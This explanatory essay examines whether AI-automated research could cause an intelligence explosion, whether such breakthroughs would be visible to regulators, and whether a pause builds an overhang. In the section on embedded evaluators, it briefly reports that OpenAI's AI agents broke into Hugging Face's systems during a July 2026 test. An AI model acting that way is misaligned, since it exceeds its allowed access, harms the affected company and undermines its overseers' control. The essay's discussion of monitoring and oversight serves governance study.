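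Training a large model takes months, so the loop could also slow down while laboratories train each new one. Forethought thinks this would delay an explosion without preventing it, since developers could use some of their efficiency gains to finish sooner. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still use ten times as much effective compute. This works as long as each gain is big enough to both shorten the run and improve the model. Developers could also improve the software around a model, or adjust the model after its main training, without starting again.

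### Research needs experiments

AI systems doing research would still have to test their ideas, which requires chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a million such systems might spend most of their time waiting for the same computers. This is the most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion, and its strength depends on how well reasoning can replace experiments.

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mixture of inputs produces. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a common type called CES, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

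F = (½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is the effective research effort, K is compute for experiments, and L is labour, from people or from AI. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits the research effort, however much labour is added.

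An elasticity of 0.5 makes the formula much simpler:

F = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ K + ½ ÷ L)

If K and L both start at 1, F also starts at 1. If K stays at 1 while L grows towards infinity, ½ ÷ L shrinks towards zero and F rises towards 2, so unlimited labour only doubles output. The table shows the effect of extra labour at other elasticities, also with compute held at its starting level. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

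| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 900 times as much | 2.0 | 8.2 | 30 | 240 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

Davidson and Houlden's model assumes an elasticity of 1. If the true figure is even slightly lower, their loop must eventually stall on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then be possible only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. They consider that implausible. Even so, at an elasticity of 0.8, research effort could rise as much as 16-fold before the lack of compute stopped it, so a laboratory might get several years of software progress in one year.

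To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee. If they need both in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly change. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute:

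ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The elasticity, which is the slope of the best-fit line, came out at 2.58. That would mean that thinking can replace compute very well and that a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it would allow, which is research compute divided by the compute of a full training run. They did this because researchers at a leading laboratory may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing. With this change, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

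The results differ because the prices moved in opposite directions. A single arithmetic operation got much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment close to the size of the latest model got more expensive. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If compute got cheaper, the growing share suggests that it was replacing researchers' labor. If compute got more expensive, labor probably couldn't easily replace it.

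Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI, however, estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The assumption especially weakens the estimate near zero, which comes from comparing companies and years with the same amount of training compute. Since research compute is always a third of that amount, only the number of staff can differ. The result may therefore reflect the assumption more than how the laboratories work. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

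The idea behind the second version still matters because it challenges a common answer to the compute objection. Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu reply in a footnote that better algorithms improve the full-sized model by the same proportion. If researchers have to test ideas at nearly that level, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

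Davidson and Houlden use the same fact to argue the opposite. Laboratories have had far more compute each year, but their best models have grown with it, so the number of near-frontier experiments they can run hasn't risen. Algorithms kept improving anyway. Holding compute fixed may therefore slow progress less than it seems, so Davidson and Houlden lower r only from 4 to 3. Their argument is persuasive against an elasticity of zero, because if extra researchers were useless without extra experiments, the laboratories would have gained nothing from years of hiring. It is weaker against an elasticity of 0.5 or 0.8, because no laboratory has ever increased its research staff 900-fold while its compute stayed the same.

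Better researchers might also be able to learn enough from smaller experiments. If someone can predict how a full-sized model will behave from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand tests instead of one. Whitfill and Wu include this skill in their formula but assume it never changes. If AI systems became much better than people at predicting from small tests, the shortage of compute would limit research less, though ideas like the transformer, whose advantage is small in small tests, would still be hard to judge.

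### What AI contributed to research in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing a significant part of the work at leading laboratories, so researchers could study the loop directly as well as draw on evidence from older fields. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures came from ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

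The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and at no cost, people would have only the remaining 74% to do and would finish about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude's help with work it doesn't lead increases the gain, while waiting for experiments reduces it. Even if AI led half of the work, this simple calculation suggests that the speed would only double. The largest gains would come as the last few tasks were automated.

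Cunningham and colleagues turn the question into a test that companies could repeat with each new model. They calculate how much each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index must increase research effort for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Based on the relation between compute and index scores, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, so those 4.5 points must double research effort just to maintain the pace, or increase it by about 15% per point.

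The actual figure seems to have been lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't found any clear benefit from AI in software engineering, and one well-known experiment found that it slowed programmers down. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher in 2026. In a survey published with another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would add only 48% to research effort, and without more people or chips the next doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

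Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. A 2-fold gain over 16 points would be only 4% per point. Labour is also only one part of research effort, so doubling staff productivity would less than double the total.

Other errors could go the opposite way. The 15% threshold is based on efficiency growing 3-fold a year. With Ho's 10-fold estimate, it falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain per point would be enough for progress to accelerate. The average over 16 points could also be lower than the recent gain per point. Suppose AI had made researchers twice as productive after the first 12 points and four times as productive after all 16. The last four points would then have added 19% each, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues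 expect the gain per point to keep rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their conclusion that there was no self-sustaining acceleration in 2026 is reasonable, but it is weak evidence about 2027 or 2028.

Several figures they collected suggest that AI's contribution was growing quickly:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
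- When Anthropic compared research decisions made by people and by Claude, the 2025 models did better half the time and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures inputs rather than results. If research effort has suddenly grown much faster while efficiency keeps improving at the old rate, r must be lower than the past record suggests. The Capabilities Index had also risen fairly steadily since 2024, so the extra work hadn't yet obviously sped up improvement in the models.

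A METR experiment shows how AI researchers can be useful and still run out of ideas. METR asked AI agents to make nanoGPT train faster, which human programmers had already been competing to do. The human work had cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars in a run, further spending achieved almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches but can't reach the high ones. A laboratory with a million such agents would mostly get the same few ideas from each. However, the agents' results come from a single run, and better models may find harder improvements.

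### Which improvements would AI find?

AI systems are best at problems where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. They may be much worse at problems that take months of expensive training to check, such as whether a new design will learn better at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that stage becomes, the other still uses the same amount of compute, so total efficiency can at most double. Gains from software tuning are also limited, since a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

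The loop could also speed up without making AI much more useful elsewhere. AI systems might become very good at optimising algorithms, proving theorems and writing software, while their judgement in medicine or management improved slowly for lack of suitable data. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one. It could still be dangerous, because AI systems might also become very good at breaking into computers, another task whose results a program can check.

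Algorithms that pay off only at large scale would be a further obstacle on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which T is training compute and capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10 and researchers raise A from 5 to 10, capability doubles from 50 to 100. If they then raise A to 1,000, capability stays at 100, because the computer is too small to benefit. Many new ideas from AI systems would therefore not raise capability until the laboratory had more hardware. But researchers may have concentrated on large-scale methods only because they expected more chips every year. If the supply of new chips stopped, or if a company told its AI systems to make progress with the chips it had, the systems might find ideas that suit small computers, which people have had little reason to look for.

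All these estimates of r describe gradual improvement of existing methods, so they would be a poor guide to a change of paradigm. Forethought cites a survey of many families of algorithms, including some not used in AI. For very large problems, close to half of them had hardly improved in decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year. A new kind of learner could belong to either group, so its r might be far from 1.2.

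A paradigm shift would also distort the measure of progress. Davidson and Houlden count each tenfold increase in effective compute as one year of progress, so 30 years of progress would require a 10^30-fold gain in efficiency. They consider this very unlikely, and conclude that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times as fast as today without a major paradigm shift. But they add that such a shift could bring enormous progress with little increase in effective compute. If AI systems discovered the learner that Byrnes expects, a thousandfold saving in training compute would count as only three years of progress, even if the new system could do things that no language model could learn to do with any amount of compute.

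It is uncertain whether AI could make such a discovery. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI systems doing research will be better at improvements that show up directly in test scores than at major breakthroughs, such as ways for a model to learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings. Still, a system that only tried to raise its test scores might find a method that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. The AI systems that discovered the method could start using it themselves as soon as the laboratory had trained the next model.

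## Would a dangerous breakthrough be visible in advance?

A laboratory that discovered a much better learning method would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret. But it would still need chips to turn the method into a powerful system. People who expect plenty of warning argue that the most dangerous systems will come from the largest training runs, which are hard to hide.

### The biggest spenders get there first

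*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. Training a program to recognise ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who spends the same amount gets a better model. Every improvement in efficiency has both effects, so the company with the most compute stays ahead while others reach its previous level.

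Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. The largest laboratory can afford 10^27 and a smaller company 10^25, and neither buys more chips. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year and both get every improvement, the laboratory can build the dangerous system after 2.1 years and the company after 6.3. The world has 4.2 years between the two, and in general

warning time = ln(ratio of the two compute budgets) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

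The warning time shrinks to 2.6 years with a 6-fold yearly gain, and to just over one year with a 60-fold gain. Governments could use this time to study the first system and prepare for copies of it. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that a leading laboratory could use its better model to find and fix security holes before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where a strong model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one had designed.

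The first system would also be easy to notice. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that uses a lot of electricity, and that only a few companies can make such chips. Algorithms and data are much easier to copy and hide. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far, using more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas.

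### Efficiency and spending

This argument would fail if better algorithms led companies to buy fewer chips. Many commentators expected them to do so after DeepSeek-V3 matched Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the training compute. But Epoch AI argued that efficiency gains would probably raise spending on compute.

Economists would settle this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between AI and all other goods and services. In the standard model,

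spending on AI ÷ spending on everything else = constant × (relative price of AI)^(1 − σ)

A tenfold fall in the price of AI multiplies spending on AI relative to everything else by ten if σ is 2, but cuts it to about a third of its previous level if σ is 0.5.

The cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. As computing got cheaper, American spending on computers rose at first, from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. Then the share fell, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. So far AI resembles the period before 2000, since spending on AI compute has grown more than a thousandfold while algorithms have improved quickly. Epoch AI gives two reasons why better algorithms can increase spending. A better algorithm makes a large training run more worthwhile because it produces a better model, and cheaper AI can replace other things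 businesses pay for, especially labour. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so AI that could do all human work might raise the hardware share 100-fold.

Given the record, it is very unlikely that efficiency gains have greatly reduced spending. The record is weaker evidence that they caused the increase, because investors might have paid for bigger models anyway. The leading developers have kept using enormous amounts of hardware while their methods improved, which is the important point for advance warning.

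### How much compute did past inventions take?

Researchers need compute to discover better algorithms as well as to use them, so large experiments might give an early sign of a breakthrough. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the size of the experiments behind 36 improvements that developers had used in the main training stage of Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. He used the original paper on each improvement to estimate the total compute and the speed of the hardware. The table gives some examples, with hardware speed given as an equivalent number of H100s.

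| Innovation | Year | Compute in the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | less than 0.1 |
| Tensor parallelism, which splits a model across chips | 2019 | 7 × 10^22 | 64 |
| PTD-P, which combines several ways of splitting a model | 2021 | negligible | about 480 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | unknown |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
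| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 4 × 10^23 | unknown |

Nine of the 36 took negligible compute. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed hundreds of chips at once, because their purpose was to make many chips work together.

Barnett then asked which innovations a legal cap on compute would have blocked. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if each project had been limited to either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s. On his figures, a limit equal to GPT-3's training compute would have blocked only multi-token prediction, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have blocked nothing. No project whose hardware is known used more than about 480 H100-equivalents, while OpenAI probably had 870,000 for research at the end of 2025.

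Among algorithmic innovations that took a measurable amount of compute to develop, the total compute used per innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used has grown 2.1-fold a year. If this continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Experiments of that size would be easier to notice, but they would still use only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train leading models in 2025.

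These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, both of which can take a lot of hardware. They also leave out anything that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic discovered and kept secret. On the other hand, researchers who faced a cap would probably have found ways to run the same tests on less hardware. We therefore can't tell from the study exactly how much hardware a laboratory uses to reach a breakthrough, but it shows that published breakthroughs have often needed very little.

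The transformer's advantage grows with scale, but its inventors trained all their models on machines whose eight chips together were slower than a single H100. Sanderson and colleagues point out that researchers often discover scale-dependent innovations in small experiments. Someone monitoring compute would have missed the transformer's invention in 2017 but seen the huge training runs that later turned it into GPT-3 and GPT-4. Monitoring might give no warning of an idea that worked fully on eight chips, but it would probably give similar warning of another idea that needed scale. The time between invention and huge runs could be much shorter now that the data centres already exist.

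### What outsiders can miss

A data centre looks much the same from outside whatever algorithm it runs. A laboratory could switch to a training method a thousand times more efficient and still use the same chips and electricity. Higher spending can even make a particular run easier to hide. A developer with as many chips as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in less than three weeks on 1% of them, leaving the other 99% for its usual work.

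Research papers used to reveal new methods. As Pilz and colleagues point out, OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Discoveries now spread mainly through leaks, people changing jobs, and other laboratories finding the same thing. Secrecy gives the world more time before anyone copies a dangerous system, but it also makes outsiders less likely to know the system exists.

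GPT-5 shows that training compute can be a misleading guide to capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, though it was better at useful tasks such as coding. OpenAI had found that more post-training, when a model practises reasoning, could replace much of pre-training, when it first learns to predict text. In a simplified example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance. OpenAI could probably have made GPT-5 stronger by using the new techniques on a larger model, but that would have taken more experiments, and its competitors were close behind.

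Epoch AI expected the next major model to use more compute again, and Astra's record-breaking run suggests that it did. OpenAI's total research spending never fell. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for experiments and training in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Outsiders could therefore see that OpenAI was doing a great deal of research, but they couldn't tell from the size of its final training run how good the model would be. For two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute.

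Some dangerous systems may never need much compute. DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help people design biological weapons.

A sudden discovery could also remove the warning time. In the example with the laboratory and the smaller company, the dangerous ability needs 10^28 FLOP. If somebody published a method a thousand times more efficient, it would need 10^25, and both could start training the same day instead of 4.2 years apart. The argument that big laboratories get there first assumes that improvements are small compared with the gap in compute and that everyone gets them at the same time. If the smaller company made the discovery and kept it secret, it could overtake the laboratory.

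Byrnes's scenario would give even less warning. He expects researchers to develop the new learner on a few chips and reach superintelligence before anyone has deployed it widely, so neither a huge training run nor an impressive product would come first.

The warning could be short even without a breakthrough. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that new abilities of the best models are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Developers with little compute can release or copy models they could not have invented. MIT IDE (2026), a digital-economy research group at MIT, expects modestly funded models to approach the best ones because each extra dollar of training compute brings a smaller improvement. Pilz and colleagues agree that this would happen in fields with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits,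 where programs were already over 99% accurate in the early 2000s, but they don't think most abilities are close to a ceiling. If they are right, the leading developers will keep reaching new abilities first, which will give others some warning, but perhaps only a few months.

### Fixed reporting thresholds

Suppose a law requires developers to report every training run above 10^25 FLOP, the figure the European Union wrote into its AI Act, and that a dangerous ability needs exactly that much today. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, the time until the ability needs only a tenth as much is

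t = ln 10 ÷ ln g

The table uses the lower and higher estimates of efficiency growth for leading models, and the fastest estimate of catch-up progress. The last column assumes a three-month run at 35% of the chips' maximum speed. Today such a run would need about 3,700 H100s.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the ability needs 10^24 FLOP | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | H100s needed after two years |
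|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 410 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^23 | 100 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1 |

Just after the time in the second column, a developer could build the dangerous system with less than a tenth of the compute that triggers a report. At $3 an hour for each H100, that compute would cost about $2.4 million, down from $24 million. The 60-fold rate may not last. Part of it comes from copying existing models, but a regulator worried about copies can't ignore that part.

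A fixed threshold would still cover the largest laboratories, whose training runs keep growing. If dangerous abilities appear there first, the law would give notice of the first dangerous system but not of later ones trained with less compute.

Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but they would need to know how fast efficiency was improving. If they lowered it 3-fold a year while the true gain was 6-fold, after three years a developer could do eight times as much with an unreported run as when the law began. This mistake is more likely when companies don't publish their methods. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as training compute. Epoch AI asks, for example, whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data.

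A lower threshold also covers more people. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. At 10^22 FLOP, a reporting rule would apply to a three-month run on four H100s, which many universities could do.

Regulators can only adjust a compute threshold for progress they know about. A discovery that made training a thousand times more efficient would immediately cut the compute needed for a given capability from 10^25 FLOP to 10^22. If the inventor kept it secret, regulators would still be setting the threshold by the old trend.

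### Watching the models' errors

Regulators could instead monitor what developers get from their compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure for this. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a record of how well the company's models predict text before post-training. The measure is the average of

−ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

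over a fixed text that the model hasn't seen, in this case some of OpenAI's own code. Researchers call it log-perplexity or pre-training loss, and lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's score of about 0.91 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of 40%. A score of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

A better algorithm lowers the loss without extra compute, so this measure can reveal an improvement that a count of chips would miss. It seems to have revealed one at OpenAI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the METR evaluation group, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Outsiders learned this only when OpenAI published the figures in late November,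 about nine months after the change.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index showed nothing similar, rising at its usual rate between August 2025 and September 2026. Public tests may have missed an important change, or the fall in loss may exaggerate how much more capable the models became. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models improved greatly through post-training. Compared with that slow earlier trend, the recent fall looks more dramatic than progress as a whole. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error, and that OpenAI says it had little test data.

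Even an accurate loss figure doesn't show what a model can do. OpenAI found that important abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared at losses below 0.8, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. At about 0.76, a model began solving, one after another, mathematical problems that had been open for years. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

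He wants laboratories to agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and not to pass them until they can monitor their models better. He thinks this is urgent because AI research systems could produce many advances in pre-training in quick succession as soon as 2027. However, OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mainly to years of investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

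For now, nobody can compare laboratories this way. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies usually treat these figures as trade secrets and that no comparable ones are available from OpenAI's competitors. Companies also split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which changes the scores. A learner that didn't work by predicting text, like the one Byrnes expects, might have no such score.

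### Evaluators inside the laboratories

People could also watch for a breakthrough from inside AI companies. Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face during a test, and Apollo Research says that checking finished models couldn't have prevented the break-in. An evaluator who could test a model repeatedly during training might notice a sudden new ability months before the public did.

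The first such evaluators started work in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people received company computers and office space and that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval.

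In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and METR will start by looking for bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

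These assessments mainly examine whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work. An evaluator might notice a large gain in efficiency but not be free to explain it. Anthropic describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and METR has to leave out some details of model architecture. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence from a report, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can then tell readers how the removal affects its conclusions. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express) that OpenAI and Anthropic sought much stricter control in early October, fearing that trade secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic disputes that this describes all of its discussions.

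A new learning method would be about the most valuable trade secret a laboratory could have, so evaluators might be able to warn the public that a model had improved suddenly but not explain why. That warning would still help a government decide whether to intervene, but other regulators wouldn't learn how far to lower their compute thresholds. The agreements are also voluntary and cover only companies already under close observation, so no evaluator would be involved if a small group made the breakthrough on a few rented chips.

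## Does slowing AI development build up an overhang?

A pause overhang builds up if training stops while chips and methods keep improving. When training resumes, developers could use all those improvements in a single run, and capability might jump suddenly. Some people conclude that steady progress is safer than a pause.

### The case for starting early

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for a gradual transition to AGI, which would give people time to understand AI systems, adapt the economy and write laws while the stakes are fairly low. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman considers four futures, in which AGI comes soon or late and then improves slowly or quickly. He says many people at OpenAI think an early AGI that improves slowly would be safest, and that an early arrival makes slow improvement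 more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

The next month, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Opponents could answer that a pause would only store up progress for later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, another forum post, makes this argument about bans on large training runs. It adds that time during takeoff is more valuable than time beforehand, so people should be willing to give up some now to have more later.

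Altman's reasoning confused some readers. One commenter pointed out that developers in 2023 could still increase their compute a great deal, so an AGI built soon would have plenty of extra hardware available. Another thought Altman was imagining that everyone stopped work for ten years, after which AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. AGI could also take ten years if researchers worked steadily, but only stopping work creates a pause overhang.

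### A two-year pause in numbers

In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts argues that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if developers can catch up with where they would have been without the limit, and either the limit ends suddenly or somebody evades it.

Suppose effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, 4-fold from better chips and 3-fold from better methods, and a government stops all new training runs for two years. The table gives the effective compute of the best model, with today's level as 1. In the partial case, chips and methods each improve only 2-fold a year during the pause. The table ignores the months the first new run would take.

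| Time | No pause | Pause, full catch-up | Pause, partial catch-up | Pause, no catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 2 years, just before the limit ends | 144 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Just after the limit ends | 144 | 144 | 16 | 1 |
| After 3 years | 1,728 | 1,728 | 192 | 12 |

With full catch-up, the world gets two years of progress at once and ends up where it would have been anyway. Without catch-up, there is no jump and everything happens two years later. For cases in between, let g be the usual yearly growth in effective compute, h the yearly growth in what developers could achieve during the pause, and T the length of the pause in years. Then

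jump = T × ln h ÷ ln g

delay = T − jump

If g is 12, h is 4 and T is 2, the jump equals 1.1 years of ordinary progress and the lasting delay is 0.9 years.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a forum post from August 2023, criticizes people for often not saying whether they think an overhang makes a pause harmful or only less helpful than it looks. In the partial case, the two-year pause is clearly less helpful than it looks, because it gains only 0.9 years of preparation. It is harmful only if the jump of 1.1 years does more damage than that extra preparation can prevent.

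A pause can delay a dangerous ability even if developers fully catch up afterwards. If the ability needs 12 times today's effective compute, developers would reach it after one year without a pause and after two years with one. But with the pause, they would jump straight to a system with 12 times the effective compute the ability needs.

### Can developers skip a step?

Full catch-up assumes that a laboratory could succeed on its first attempt at a training run 144 times larger than its last. To test this, AI Impacts suggests a thought experiment about how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if somebody had carried out a training run of the same size in 2018. It would probably have been much weaker, because nobody had yet made the Chinchilla correction, for instance, or learned how to keep thousands of chips working together on one model.

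AI Impacts also expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the laboratory did one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Each generation of models helps produce the next by bringing in money, attracting staff, generating data and speeding up research. A laboratory that stops training loses some of these benefits, so the result should lie somewhere between the two extremes in the table, though AI Impacts doesn't claim to know where.

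How quickly developers catch up after a pause matters as well as how far. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* addresses the view that most safety research will happen in the last few years before superintelligence, when researchers can study nearly superhuman models. A pause would shorten this period only if developers then used up the backlog faster than they would have passed through the same stages anyway. If those stages would normally take two years, developers would have to use up the backlog within months, or perhaps a year, for the pause to do much harm. The paper considers this unlikely. OpenAI's competitors took years to follow GPT-3 even though they could easily afford to, which supports the paper's view. However, today's laboratories already have the data centres and the experience, so they may catch up faster.

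### Would the chips keep coming?

The author mainly argues that a pause would reduce demand for everything AI progress needs. Investors would put less money into chips, factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Many improvements also depend on earlier ones, so developers might need nearly as long to work through them after a pause as they would have without one.

A defender of the overhang argument replies with a calculation for a three-year pause. Nvidia releases three new generations of graphics chips, each four times as good as the last, so the same money buys 64 times as much compute. Better algorithms supply another factor of 64, and developers double what they are willing to spend every year. The first new training run is then

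64 × 64 × 8 ≈ 32,000

times as large as the last one.

This is far too high. Nvidia took more than two years to replace the chip in the defender's example, so three generations would take closer to seven years than three. The example also implies more progress with a pause than without one, since three years of uninterrupted growth would raise effective compute only 1,728-fold at 12-fold a year, and about 13,800-fold even at 24-fold a year.

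Other defenders argue, more convincingly, that people would still want chips to run the models they already have. This argument looks stronger now than it did in 2023, because in 2026 AI agents used so much compute that rental prices rose, and a ban on training wouldn't have removed that demand. But OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025, and if a ban had freed that half, customers might not have bought all of it at the same price. Investors also pay for new data centres partly because they expect better models to increase demand for them. The supply of chips would probably keep growing during a short pause and slow down during a long one. A commenter guesses that a pause would discourage many people from entering the field only if it lasted at least five years and people expected it to continue.

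### How a limit ends

A limit on AI development can release an overhang only if the limit ends. AI Impacts lists several ways this might happen suddenly: the law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival country made an alarming advance, as the Soviet Union did with the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Past bans on other technologies have seldom ended so completely, according to Heninger's survey.

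Foreign competition seems the most likely reason for a pause to end suddenly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China was six or seven months behind the United States in late 2026, and would have been 13 or 14 months behind if its laboratories hadn't been able to follow American ones. China could therefore catch up less than halfway through a two-year American pause, which could then end in a panic. But ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down somewhat and stay ahead, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to learn from.

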